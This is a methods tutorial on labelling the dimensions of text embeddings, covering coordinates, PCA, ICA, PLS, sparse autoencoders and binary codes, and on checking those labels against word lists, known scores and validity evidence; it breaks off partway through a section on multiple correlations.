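# Interpreting the dimensions of text embeddings with word lists, known scores and representative texts

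## What an embedding dimension is and what a label for it claims

A text embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a computer model calculates for a piece of text, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Search engines use embeddings to find documents that answer a question in different words, and psychologists and social scientists use them to study large numbers of diaries, survey answers and news reports. The numbers aren't labeled. Koch, Harari and colleagues (2026) found in *Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life* that the 482nd number in the embedding of a spoken diary entry helped to predict how content the speaker felt. This finding is useful but rather unsatisfying, because nobody decided what the 482nd number should stand for.

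Researchers in this position usually try to name the number. They may name a *coordinate*, which is one number in a fixed position, a *direction*, which is a weighted sum of coordinates that also gives every text a score, or a feature that a second model has learned from the embeddings. Each of these is a *dimension*, and its name is a *label*. The obvious way to check a label is to have people read and judge the texts, but much published work does not use such readers. How far to trust the resulting labels depends on how embeddings are produced and on exactly what a researcher means by labeling a dimension.

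### From a text to a list of numbers

An embedding model first splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a starting list of numbers. A stack of processing layers (a *transformer*) then adjusts each token's list based on the tokens around it, so "bank" gets different numbers in a text about rivers than in one about loans. The last layer outputs one list per token, and *pooling* reduces these to a single list for the whole text.

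Google's Gemini Embedding 2 averages the token lists position by position, then multiplies the result by a table of weights (a linear projection) to get 3,072 numbers (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, *Gemini Embedding 2*, 2026). The table starts with random values, which training adjusts. *EmbeddingGemma* (2025) describes a small open model that does the same with two projections instead of one. The models in *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead add a marker to the end of the text and keep only that marker's list from the last layer, which gives between 1,024 and 4,096 numbers depending on the size of the model. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) reports that last-token embeddings get sharply worse as texts grow longer, because a single token has to represent the whole text. Training can evidently make up for much of this, since the largest Qwen3 model scores 70.6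 on a multilingual benchmark, compared with 69.9 for Gemini Embedding 2. Still, anyone interpreting a last-token embedding might want to check whether a dimension depends on how the texts end.

Three coordinates are enough to show the arithmetic. The numbers below are invented.

| Text | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I feel so alone tonight." | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
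| "I miss my sister and I can't sleep." | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| "The last train never came." | −0.33 | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| "The match ended early after an hour of heavy rain." | −0.67 | 0.33 | −0.67 |

The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings is the *cosine*, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists position by position, adding the products, and dividing by the length of each list (here always 1, apart from rounding). For the two lonely texts, that gives 0.67 × 0.67 + 0.67 × 0.33 + 0.33 × 0.67, or about 0.89. The texts about the train and the match also have a cosine of 0.89, while "I feel so alone tonight" and the match text have a cosine of −0.44. The average of coordinates 1 and 3 is an example of a direction, and the four texts score 0.50, 0.67, −0.50 and −0.67 on it.

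Training is a matter of getting the cosines right. Shanbhogue and colleagues feed their model pairs, each with a query and a text that matches it, and the matches of other queries serve as wrong answers. In its simplest form, the quantity that training tries to make small is

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) ]

where s⁺ is the cosine between the query and its match, each s⁻ is a cosine with a wrong answer, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply differences count. Take "I feel so alone tonight" as the query, the text about the sister as its match, the other two as wrong answers, and τ = 0.5. The loss is then 0.21. If the cosine with the match had been only 0.50, the loss would have been 0.42, and training would have pushed the weights harder to bring the two texts together.

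This formula uses only cosines. It has no term that rewards coordinate 17 for representing anything, and rotating the whole space would change the coordinates but leave every cosine the same. Shanbhogue and colleagues also train the first 768 and the first 1,536 coordinates to work as shorter embeddings, which gives the order of the coordinates some significance but does not attach a topic or trait to any of them. Koch and colleagues used an older language model, RoBERTa-large, which was trained to predict hidden words, and that task does not assign meanings to coordinates either.

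A coordinate may still track something, but someone has to discover what. In *ISBC*, Iacus and Qi (2026) compress embeddings into a handful of yes-or-no dimensions. They state that even these have no content fixed in advance, and they work out what each one is about afterwards, from the documents it picks out and from existing annotations.

In the table, coordinate 1 is high for the first two texts. It could represent sadness, but it could equally represent the word "I", private life or night-time. Coordinate 2 is higher for the two texts that are five words long, so it may only track how short a text is. Real embeddings have the same problem. *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (Plisiecki, 2026) cites evidence that word frequency, capital letters and punctuation can dominate the geometry of modern embeddings, which developers tune for prediction and search but rarely for measurement.

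### Three things a label can mean

Suppose a researcher writes "sadness" beside coordinate 1. The most modest reading is an *association claim*: in this collection, texts with higher scores on the coordinate tend to be sadder. Supporting this claim requires a correlation with some indicator of sadness, preferably in *held-out texts*, which were not used to choose or name the dimension. Koch and colleagues report many associations of this kind. In 12,285 short recordings from 934 people, they found that transcripts scoring high on dimension 482 contained fewer words like "I" and "me". The speakers were young Americans whom an app had asked to describe their thoughts and feelings. We don't know whether dimension 482 is also related to pronoun use in news reports or business letters, because an association claim covers only the collection in which it was tested.

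Somebody who uses the coordinate as a sadness scale, say to compare two groups of patients, is making a *measurement claim*. The score then has to represent sadness itself, even when topic, length and style change. One extra text can undermine such a claim. If "I got the job and I'm thrilled" also scored 0.67 on coordinate 1, the coordinate would still be associated with sadness among the original four texts, but it would be a poor measure of it. In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) call the jump from association to measurement "measurement by renaming": someone computes a convenient geometric quantity and then refers to it by the name of a social or psychological concept. The next part of this section introduces the vocabulary needed to describe the evidence that would justify the name.

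A *use claim* is a claim about the model, that the coordinate represents sadness and the model's output depends on it. It is easy to mistake other results for evidence of a use claim. For example, Koch and colleagues fitted a statistical model on top of the embeddings, and it gives dimension 482 a large weight. That weight describes their statistical model, and RoBERTa itself may make no particular use of the coordinate.

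The clearest evidence that a model can contain information without using it comes from outside text embeddings. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, the experimenters could read the count from the numbers for the object regions, but replacing those numbers with others didn't change the model's answer. In the middle layers, they could read very little, but replacing the numbers did change the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found something similar in a language model that was judging statements as true or deceptive. Deleting features that mattered both to a *probe* (a small classifier that reads a property from a model's internal numbers) and to the model's own output changed that output far more than deleting features that only the probe relied on. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026)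 points out that a probe may also detect something that merely correlates with the property. For instance, word frequency correlates with part of speech.

Testing a use claim therefore requires an intervention, which means changing the dimension and measuring the effect on the output. For an embedding model, the output that matters is usually the cosine, but deleting almost anything changes a cosine. Setting coordinate 1 to zero in the text about the sister lowers its cosine with "I feel so alone tonight" from 0.89 to 0.60. Setting coordinate 2 to zero instead lowers it to 0.71. The first drop means little without the second for comparison. Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026) include a comparison of this sort in *Xetrieval*. They took pairs of queries and documents, found learned features that were active in both, and erased those features' directions from the document's embedding. Similarity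 fell on all seven datasets, whereas erasing features active only in the document generally raised it. This is decent evidence that the search model relies on the shared features as a set. It is weaker evidence that the label on any one of them is right, since a language model wrote the labels from texts on which the features were strongly active.

### What it takes to call something a measure

Most of the vocabulary here comes from psychological testing. *Reliability* is the degree to which a score or label stays the same when someone repeats the procedure. For example, Li and colleagues computed a gratitude score for 2,000 online comments in eight slightly different ways, changing the embedding model, the pooling and the treatment of capitals and punctuation. The agreement between the eight versions was 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and by a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.75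 is good.

*Validity* is how far a score or label captures what its user says it captures. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) repeats the textbook rule that validity requires reliability. Reliability does not guarantee validity, however. Coordinate 2 in the table comes out the same every time one runs the model, but if it tracks brevity, labelling it "calm" would still be wrong.

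In *human coding*, people rate or classify texts by written instructions, without knowing the texts' scores on the dimension. Two research assistants might each rate 300 diary entries for sadness from 0 to 3, using a codebook that settles unclear cases, such as whether exhaustion counts. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) say in *Validating LLMs in social science* that good practice involves a formal codebook, training, several coders per text, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, and discussion of the disagreements. *Direct validation* means checking a dimension against such ratings, or against another accepted measure of the exact property its label names.

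*Convergent evidence* is that a dimension relates to other measures of the property it supposedly captures. For example, a sadness score might correlate at 0.5 with the assistants' ratings of sadness. *Discriminant evidence* is that the dimension relates less to measures of other properties. The same score might correlate at only 0.1 with ratings of anger and with the length of the entry. If it correlated at 0.7 with the share of first-person pronouns, "talking about oneself" would probably be a better label than "sadness", despite the 0.5 correlation with the sadness ratings.

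The gratitude score shows how hard discriminant evidence can be to interpret. Length and punctuation accounted for about 2 per cent of the score's variation, while a set of topic features accounted for 78 per cent. Li and colleagues take the 78 per cent as a sign that the score can largely be recovered from things other than gratitude. That may be too harsh, because they built the topic features from word counts, which would include words like "thanks", so some of the 78 per cent presumably reflects gratitude itself. Adding the score to the topic and style features also improved the prediction of the human labels, though only from 0.966 to 0.983 on a scale where 1 means perfect sorting.

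Agreement with human coders also does not guarantee that a score measures what its label claims. Li and colleagues note that a toxicity score can match human ratings because both the raters and the model react to African American dialect. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons* (2026) describes a subtler case, in which a prompt meant to test whether a student has built an original argument actually detects certain vocabulary.

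Few researchers gather all of this. As recently as 2022, *Evaluating the Construct Validity of Text Embeddings with Application to Survey Questions* described itself as the first work to apply the whole framework directly to text embeddings. Li and colleagues reviewed 17 influential papers that compute scores for social concepts from text, and judged that one had solid convergent evidence and none had fully shown discriminant validity.

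### Why researchers do without coders

One reason is the amount of reading. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, twelve volunteers labelled every dimension of an image model from grids of 30 pictures, which take seconds to look at. In the diary study, 30 transcripts for each of the 1,024 coordinates, at an average of 57 words, come to about 1.76 million words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need nearly 120 hours to read them, before anyone gave a second opinion. Paying for that reading is also a problem.

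Some texts should not go to outside readers. Koch and colleagues, for example, call speech data highly sensitive and favour processing it on the speaker's own phone. Coders also need a codebook, and nobody can write one for a property that is still unknown, whatever the budget. Someone has to guess what dimension 482 tracks before anyone can rate texts for it.

Researchers give up a judgement of the property that depends on neither the model nor a word list. They also lose the discussions with coders about difficult cases, which Desai and colleagues argue are how a concept gets its boundaries in the first place. A researcher who never has to decide whether exhaustion counts as sadness may not notice that the label is vague.

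Three substitutes do most of the work in place of coders:

- Researchers correlate the dimension with a *lexicon*, a set of word lists for categories such as sadness or first-person pronouns, most often with the program Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), which reports the percentage of a text's words in each category.
- They compare the dimension with *domain scores*, which are scores on a named trait, topic or scale that exist independently of it, such as questionnaire results.
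- They read *representative texts*, which they choose for their scores on the dimension, usually the highest and the lowest.

Using several of these kinds of evidence on one label is *triangulation*, provided that each kind could have contradicted the label. If the LIWC sadness list and the top-scoring texts both point to sadness because the word "sad" appears throughout those texts, the researcher has counted one finding twice. Agreement with a tool is also weak evidence if nobody has checked that the tool works on the texts being studied. Desai and colleagues looked at studies that had a language model rate texts, and found seven papers that used an off-the-shelf tool such as LIWC as the standard of comparison. Five of them had not made this check for most of the tasks concerned. Li and colleagues rank triangulation among related proxies below agreement with one independent, validated measure.

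## Choosing which dimensions to interpret

A researcher can apply word lists, known scores and representative texts to any dimension, so the first step is to choose which dimensions to interpret. An embedding of 1,024 numbers has 1,024 coordinates and infinitely many directions. A simple geometric argument suggests that the coordinates are often the wrong place to start, though most people start there because the model outputs them.

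### Why a coordinate need not be a natural unit

Suppose a model has learned exactly two properties of letters and diary entries, sadness (s) and formality (f). Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they are uncorrelated. The model could output s and f as its two coordinates. It could equally well output

u = (s + f)/√2 and v = (f − s)/√2

which are the same axes turned by 45 degrees. A diary entry with s = 2 and f = 0 then becomes (1.41, −1.41), and a condolence letter with s = 1 and f = 1 becomes (1.41, 0). The cosine between them is 0.71 before the turn and 0.71 after it. But u now correlates at 0.71 with sadness and at 0.71 with formality, while v correlates at −0.71 with sadness and at 0.71 with formality. Someone who read the texts with the highest u would find a lot of condolence letters and might well call the coordinate "solemnity". That's a sensible name for a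 blend, but the blend exists only because of how the axes happened to fall.

The same holds in any number of dimensions. A rotation multiplies every embedding by an orthogonal matrix Q, meaning one for which QᵀQ is the identity matrix. For any two embeddings x and y,

(Qx)·(Qy) = xᵀQᵀQy = x·y

so all lengths, distances and cosines survive, which is why the training loss described earlier gives no reason to prefer one set of axes. An ordinary regression that uses all the coordinates gives none either. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces*, prove that rotating the predictors leaves every prediction for held-out data unchanged. Good prediction from an embedding is therefore no evidence that its individual coordinates mean anything.

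Meaningful features may still partly align with the coordinate axes, because some components of a neural network treat each coordinate separately. Normalisation layers multiply each coordinate by its own learned factor, and activation functions apply a nonlinear function to each one. Adam, a very common training algorithm, also adjusts its step size separately for each weight, which can have the same effect. A final linear projection, like the one in Gemini Embedding 2, can mix the features across coordinates again. The degree of alignment has to be measured for each model.

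The best-documented special cases are *outlier coordinates*, a few positions whose values are far larger than the rest. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) describes work from 2021 which found that removing such coordinates damages the language model BERT. In the same year, Timkey and van Schijndel showed that a few "rogue dimensions" can dominate cosine similarity. For example, if "I feel so alone tonight" and the text about the rained-off match both gained a fourth coordinate with the value 3, their cosine would rise from −0.44 to 0.86. The 2026 paper examined nineteen text encoders and found that where a few coordinates dominated, similarity measures that limit the influence of any single coordinate did better than cosine. Removing the dominant coordinates confirmed that they caused the gap.

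Timkey and van Schijndel addressed this by standardising each coordinate across texts, which removes a constant offset like the 3. Standardising is also worthwhile before looking for directions, because otherwise the largest directions may be the outliers again. An outlier coordinate affects how the model works, but it doesn't necessarily represent a topic or a trait.

### Raw coordinates picked by a penalised regression

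A researcher who wants raw coordinates anyway has to pick a few out of hundreds. The usual tool is a penalised regression such as the *lasso*, which predicts an outcome y from the coordinates x by minimising

Σᵢ (yᵢ − α − β·xᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

The second term penalizes each weight in proportion to its absolute size, which sets many weights to exactly zero and leaves a short list of coordinates. Anyone with the same embedding model can then look up those coordinates without fitting anything, an advantage over most of the alternatives. Coordinate 482 in the spoken-diary study also stood out because of its weight in a predictive model.

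The lasso's typical failure is to choose arbitrarily among correlated coordinates. Suppose coordinates 17 and 40 are both nearly equal to the sadness score. Weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) predict about equally well and have the same lasso penalty of 1, so which coordinate is selected depends on chance variation in the sample. The researcher may then label coordinate 17 and wrongly conclude that coordinate 40 has nothing to do with sadness. *Ridge regression*, which penalizes squared weights, would give (0.5, 0.5), but it doesn't drop any coordinates. Refitting the lasso on resampled texts and counting how often it keeps each coordinate gives some idea of how serious the problem is.

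The lasso also depends on the axes. Predicting sadness takes weights of (1, 0) on s and f, with a lasso penalty of 1, but weights of (0.71, −0.71) on u and v, with a penalty of 1.41. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki therefore exclude the lasso from their invariance result, which still holds for ridge regression with an equal penalty on every coordinate. Because the lasso will produce a short list of coordinates in almost any set of axes, a short list isn't evidence that the listed coordinates are natural units.

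### Principal and independent components

If the model's own axes are arbitrary, the collection of texts might supply better ones. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) looks for the direction w of length 1 on which the texts vary most,

w₁ = the w that maximises Var(w·x)

and then for the direction that varies most among those at right angles to w₁, and so on. *Truncated singular value decomposition* (SVD) approximates the table X of all embeddings as U_K S_K V_Kᵀ, where the K columns of V_K are directions and U_K S_K contains the texts' scores on them. If the researcher first subtracts the average embedding, the two methods give the same directions. If not, the first SVD direction often just points towards the average text, and a label for it would describe what all the texts share.

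The first K principal components compress the embeddings with as little reconstruction error as any K directions can. In a collection of 127,600 news items that Iacus and Qi analysed, 16 principal components captured 24.5 per cent of the variation in 1,024 coordinates, and 32 captured 35.9 per cent.

The drawback of PCA is that a direction with a lot of variation may reflect more than one property. PCA can't recover s and f from u and v, because every direction in that example has the same variance, 1. It would succeed if sadness varied more than formality and the two were uncorrelated, but researchers can rarely count on that. The top components may also reflect frequency or other quirks of the geometry. Plisiecki lists removing them as a standard repair for word embeddings, although other researchers try to name them.

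*Independent component analysis* (ICA) was originally a way to separate the voices of several people speaking in the same room. It assumes that the data are a mixture,

X = AS

where the rows of S are statistically independent sources and A is the matrix that mixes them. As *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA* (2024) explains, the method finds A and S by relying on the sources not having a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Mixing independent sources tends to make the result look more bell-shaped, so ICA searches for the axes that look least so. If most letters are not sad and a few are extremely sad, ICA could recover sadness from u and v. If both properties followed a bell curve, every rotation would look the same and ICA would fail as PCA does.

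Independent component analysis (ICA) can make the dimensions of single-word embeddings easy to interpret. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) applied it to 300-dimensional word embeddings and found that "dishes", "meat" and "noodles" scored highest on axis 16, and "cars", "car" and "ferrari" on axis 26. "Ferrari" also scored high on an axis whose top word was "italian". In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, Musil and Mareček (2022) checked such axes with an intruder test, in which people or language models try to spot a word that doesn't belong with a component's top words. They concluded that most components represent semantic features.

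*Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) stresses that ICA's components are only approximately independent, so two of them may share part of a meaning. The components also come in no order of importance, so a researcher with 300 axes has no obvious place to begin. *Axis Tour* (2024) at least arranges them so that similar axes are neighbours. A more basic worry is that this evidence concerns words. A long text blends the meanings of many words, which probably makes its scores more bell-shaped and the components harder for ICA to separate.

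### Directions fitted to an outcome

Researchers who already have a score of interest, such as a depression questionnaire, can fit a direction to it instead of hoping that one turns up. The *Supervised Semantic Differential* (SSD), which *Measuring Individual Differences in Meaning* introduced in 2025, does this for the fairly small samples that psychologists often have. It works as follows:

1. The researcher lists words for a concept, such as "immigration", and collects the words around each mention in each person's writing.
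2. The method averages the embeddings of those surrounding words into one list per person. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) uses 300-number GloVe embeddings, which give each word one fixed list, and weights common words down. A word that makes up 5 per cent of all text gets a weight of about 0.02, and a rare word gets nearly 1.
3. PCA reduces the lists to K components x̃, and an ordinary regression, y = α + β·x̃ + ε, relates them to the score y.
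4. The method scales β to length 1 and maps it back into the original space. The researcher then reads the words nearest to each end, in clusters, along with passages that match each cluster.

*Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) describes a variant that uses whole texts instead of the words around a concept.

When a text's embedding is the plain average of its words' embeddings, its score on any direction is exactly the average of its words' scores, so one can trace the direction back to words. Transformer embeddings don't break down into words so neatly. Plisiecki argues that this is partly why older word embeddings remain attractive for measurement, even though they give "bank" the same numbers in every sentence.

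The weak point of this approach is the choice of K, the number of components kept. *Interpretable Semantic Gradients in SSD* (2026) warns that too few components may merge distinct patterns, while too many may add unstable directions, and it proposes a sweep over values of K. A researcher who instead picks the K that gives the nicest word clusters is, in effect, choosing the label in advance.

PCA also orders its components by variation and ignores the score. *Partial least squares* (PLS) builds the score in from the start. Its first direction is the one whose covariance with y is largest,

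w ∝ Xᵀy

with y measured from its mean. Suppose the two lonely texts from the earlier example have sadness ratings of 3, and the texts about the train and the match have ratings of 1. The ratings minus their mean are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Multiplying each text's coordinates by these and adding up gives 2.33 for coordinate 1, 0 for coordinate 2 and 2.33 for coordinate 3. Scaled to length 1, the direction is (0.71, 0, 0.71), which ignores the coordinate that may only track brevity. For a second component, PLS removes what the first one accounts for from both the embeddings and the ratings, and repeats the calculation.

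### Testing fitted components

With hundreds of coordinates and a modest number of texts, PLS will find a direction that correlates with the outcome even if the embeddings are pure noise. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki therefore split the data in half at random many times. Each time, they fit one component on one half and correlate its predictions with the outcome in the other half. They transform each correlation to z = arctanh(r) and compute

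t = z̄ / (S √(1/J + n₂/n₁))

where z̄ and S are the mean and standard deviation of the z values, J is the number of splits, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the training and test halves. The n₂/n₁ term is there because the splits reuse the same texts. With 50 splits the square root is 1.01. It would be 0.14 if one treated the splits as independent, so leaving out the correction would make t about seven times too large.

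They recommend this test only when there are at least 25 texts and the first principal component of the standardised data explains at most a third of the variance. Otherwise, they shuffle the outcomes many times and count how often a shuffled dataset does as well as the real one. They test later components by removing the earlier ones and repeating the test, stopping at the first failure. They proved that a version with a single split controls the risk of keeping a noise component, but they rely on simulations for the repeated-split version.

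The main text example uses 13,365 English words that people had rated for *valence*, or pleasantness. Two components predicted 60.1% of the variance in held-out words, three predicted 61.9% and four predicted 62.5%. The test rejected chance for component 3 (p about 10⁻²⁴) and component 4 (p about 10⁻¹¹), although many analysts would stop at two.

This result does not show that there are four kinds of pleasantness. In simulations with a planted second influence on the outcome, the second axis was poorly aligned with that influence (cosines of 0.04 to 0.29), yet it was still significant in 80 to 100 per cent of runs. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki explain that later components mostly correct the errors of the first. In the valence data, one axis had "industrial" and "containing" at one end and "blessings" and "faithful" at the other, apparently because the first component's predictions were too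 high for emotional words and too low for technical words. Researchers often rotate the fitted components to make their word lists more readable, as was done here, but a rotated axis has no significance test of its own. The tests show only that the components jointly predict the outcome.

As a control, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki also ran an unsupervised decomposition that did not use the ratings. Its first component separated "insolent", "sanctimonious" and "ungrateful" from technical and business words, so it partly tracked valence. They attribute this to the word list, whose compilers had chosen words to span valence, which was therefore bound to account for much of the variation. If so, the result is not evidence that valence is a fundamental axis of English. Repeating the analysis on words drawn without regard to valence would be a good test of this explanation. Selection can also affect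 texts. For example, the first principal component of a collection of posts from a depression forum may well track mood because of how the researcher collected the posts.

### Sparse autoencoder features

The methods described so far give at most as many dimensions as there are coordinates. There may be far more properties to represent than that. A model can still represent them by giving them overlapping directions, as long as only a few are relevant to any one text. This is called *superposition*, and it would explain why single coordinates so often seem to mix unrelated properties.

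A *sparse autoencoder* tries to undo the overlap. Leaving out constant terms, it computes

z = top-k(Wx) and x̂ = Wᵀz

where W has many more rows than x has coordinates, and top-k keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts W so that the reconstruction x̂ comes close to x. Each entry of z is a *feature*, with its own direction in the embedding space.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder on about 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences. It turns the 1,024 coordinates of the embedding model E5 into 12,288 features, of which 32 are active in each sentence. These features reproduce 92.6 per cent of the variation in the coordinates. A language model labelled the features, some of which are very specific. One responds to the number 21, another to reports of where a storm hit hardest, and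 another to sentences with "there is".

A specific feature isn't always meaningful. One feature is active for the football club Ajax, the warship Ajax and the Greek hero Ajax, so it tracks a string of letters. Another groups "Rosetta" with "Rosemont Elementary". There is also no obviously correct number of features. Tripling it from 4,096 to 12,288 raised the share of variation reproduced only from 91.4 to 92.6 per cent, which gives little reason to think that either dictionary contains the true list of concepts.

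A more practical problem is that most features are rare. The median feature was active in about one sentence in 100,000, or 38 of the 3.8 million, so most features might never appear in a study of 5,000 diary entries. Since 32 features are active in every sentence, the average feature must be active in about 0.26 per cent of sentences, some 260 times the median, which means a small minority of features accounts for most activations. Anyone using a ready-made dictionary should probably count how many of their own texts activate a feature before trying to name it.

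### Short binary codes

*Interpretable Sparse Binary Coding* (ISBC), the yes-or-no coding that Iacus and Qi published in November 2026, goes in the opposite direction, with only 8 to 32 dimensions, or *bits*, per text. A small neural network turns the embedding into a probability for each bit, and a bit counts as on when its probability exceeds 0.5. A linear decoder tries to rebuild the embedding from the bits alone. Training minimises

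loss = reconstruction + λ·activity + balance + 0.05·decorrelation + 0.1·entropy

The reconstruction term is the error of the rebuilt embedding. The activity term keeps the number of active bits per text near a target, usually six out of sixteen, and λ rises whenever that number is too far from the target. The balance term makes every bit active about equally often. The decorrelation term penalizes bits that duplicate one another, and the entropy term pushes probabilities towards 0 or 1.

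Iacus and Qi removed each term in turn to see what it contributed. Without the balance term, six bits were always on and ten were always off, so every text had the same code. Without the reconstruction term, the effective number of distinct patterns fell from about 2,501 to 47. Removing the decorrelation term had little effect.

The main test used embeddings from the smallest Qwen3 model for AG News, a set of 127,600 news items labelled World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech. The sixteen bits captured 16.0 per cent of the variation, compared with 24.5 per cent for sixteen principal components. The bits kept much more of the information that distinguishes the topics than of the overall variation. A simple classifier identified the topic with 85.6 per cent balanced accuracy (the average over the four topics) from the bits and 91.1 per cent from the full embeddings. Training took about eleven minutes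 on a laptop once the embeddings had been computed.

Bits also allow clean comparisons. Iacus and Qi compared two groups of texts, both almost entirely about sports, whose codes differed only in bit 8. When the bit was on, 45.8 per cent of texts mentioned touchdowns or quarterbacks and 1.5 per cent mentioned home runs or innings. When it was off, the figures were 1.6 and 23.9 per cent. "American football" looks like a good label for bit 8, at least while the other fifteen bits keep these values. Iacus and Qi chose the terms after reading samples, so the counts describe the contrast but don't independently test it.

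A complete pattern of sixteen bits, which Iacus and Qi call a *profile*, is much less stable. AG News produced 12,174 profiles, 4,445 of which occurred only once. When the researchers retrained the code from different random starting values, the two sets of profiles grouped the texts in only weakly similar ways, scoring 0.147 to 0.181 on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They therefore describe profiles as partly dependent on initialisation.

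Individual bits also matched poorly across runs. The average shared information between each bit and its best match in another run was 0.163 to 0.173 on a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.47 for bits that are on about 37.5 per cent of the time. A label for bit 8 therefore applies only to one trained encoder, and a second run may have no bit for American football. Results are more stable when the encoder is kept fixed. When Iacus and Qi applied a saved encoder to 6,000 new texts from the same sources, 94.6 per cent fell into profiles that it had already produced, and the contrasts they checked in sentiment and subject matter persisted.

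Their comparison across eleven collections matters most for anyone interested in feelings. They measured how closely profiles matched existing annotations, again with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match:

| Collection | Topic, entity or event | Feeling or evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets about airlines | 0.509 (which airline) | 0.057 (sentiment) |
| Tweets about breaking news | 0.551 (which event) | not annotated |
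| Newsgroup posts | 0.357 (newsgroup) | not annotated |
| Reddit comments | not annotated | 0.060 (emotion) |
| Tweets annotated for emotion | not annotated | 0.083 (emotion) |

The largest group of airline tweets was almost entirely about Delta and contained complaints, praise and neutral remarks. But a poor match between groups and sentiment doesn't prove that the information about sentiment is missing. Among such single-airline groups, one bit still separated tweets that were 20.8 per cent negative from tweets that were 39.5 per cent negative. Iacus and Qi don't separate the effects of the embedding model, the collections and the compression. Still, a researcher who compresses diary entries without supervision should expect to find work, family and travel well before sadness, and would usually do better to fit a direction to a sadness score.

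### Matching the option to the purpose

| Purpose | Suitable option | What to check before labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Explain which coordinates a particular prediction model relies on | Raw coordinates from a penalised regression | Do the same coordinates survive when the texts are resampled? |
| Summarise the main variation in a collection, or shrink embeddings before a regression | PCA or truncated SVD | Do outlier coordinates, the average text or the way the collection was assembled explain the top components? |
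| Look for distinct themes with no outcome in mind | Independent components | Do similar components appear in a second run and in other texts? |
| Learn how language changes along a known score | PLS, or SSD when word-level reading matters | Does the direction predict the score in held-out texts, and does its meaning survive a change in the number of components? |
| Find narrow, specific content in a very large collection | Sparse autoencoder features | How many of the study's own texts activate the feature, and do they share a meaning or only a spelling? |
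| Sort texts into overlapping groups for reading and comparison | Short binary codes | Does the contrast return after retraining, or does the label apply only to one saved encoder? |

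## Correlating dimensions with word-list scores

A researcher who has chosen a dimension has a score for every text but doesn't yet know what the score measures. Word lists are usually the first thing to try, because a program can count the words without anyone reading the texts. LIWC gives every text a percentage for each of roughly a hundred categories, and the researcher looks for percentages that rise or fall with the score. The hard parts are deciding which correlations to believe, since there are often tens of thousands of them, and working out which words LIWC counted in a category such as "sadness".

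### From word lists to correlations

LIWC looks up each word of a text in its dictionary, which contains whole words, some longer expressions, and stems such as "happ", which matches both "happy" and "happiness". A word can belong to several categories at once. "Cried", for example, can count towards sadness, negative emotion, emotion in general, verbs and focus on the past. The score is simply

category score = 100 × (words in the category) / (all words in the text)

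In the earlier example, three of the eight words in "I miss my sister and I can't sleep" are first-person singular pronouns, so the text scores 37.5 per cent on that category. "I feel so alone tonight" scores 20 per cent, and the texts about the train and the match score 0.

The next step is to correlate these percentages with the dimension across all texts. Researchers often use Spearman's ρ, an ordinary correlation calculated on ranks, so that a few texts full of listed words don't dominate the result. The four texts rank 3.5, 3.5, 2 and 1 on coordinate 1 and 3, 4, 1.5 and 1.5 on pronoun percentage, which gives ρ = 0.89. This value means very little with so few texts, but the calculation is the same for a larger collection.

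Some categories are much easier to measure than others. *Closed- and Open-Vocabulary Approaches to Text Analysis* (Eichstaedt, Kern and colleagues) reports that a random sample of 500 words from Facebook posts contained 56 pronouns but only 11 negative emotion words. At those rates, a 57-word diary entry would contain about six pronouns and one negative emotion word. Replacing a neutral word with a second negative emotion word would double the entry's negative emotion score. A dimension may therefore correlate more strongly with pronouns than with emotion words just because the pronoun percentages are less noisy.

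Length and topic can also create a correlation. Suppose a coordinate correlates at 0.30 with the percentage of sadness words, but the coordinate correlates at 0.50 with text length and the sadness words correlate at 0.40 with it. The *partial correlation* removes the linear effect of length from both:

(0.30 − 0.50 × 0.40) / √[(1 − 0.50²)(1 − 0.40²)] = 0.13

Text length explained most of the dimension's apparent correlation with sadness. To control for topic, one can calculate the correlation within each topic or add topic indicators to a regression. This can also remove real differences in sadness, because texts about funerals are sadder than texts about football, so it makes sense to report the correlation with and without the adjustment.

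If each speaker contributes thirteen recordings, a correlation across recordings mixes differences between people, such as how talkative or gloomy they are, with each person's changes from day to day. Averaging each person's scores isolates the differences between people, and subtracting that average from each of the person's scores isolates the day-to-day changes.

### Tens of thousands of correlations

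An embedding with 768 coordinates and a lexicon with 100 categories give 76,800 correlations. Even if no coordinate were related to any category, about 5 per cent of these, or 3,840, would have p-values below .05. With 500 texts, a correlation of only 0.09 is enough to reach that threshold.

The largest chance correlation is more worrying, since it's the one a researcher is likely to report. Without any true relationship, a correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.045 for 500 texts. Among 76,800 independent draws from a bell curve, the most extreme typically lies about 4.4 standard deviations from zero, so

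largest chance correlation ≈ 4.4 / √500 ≈ 0.20

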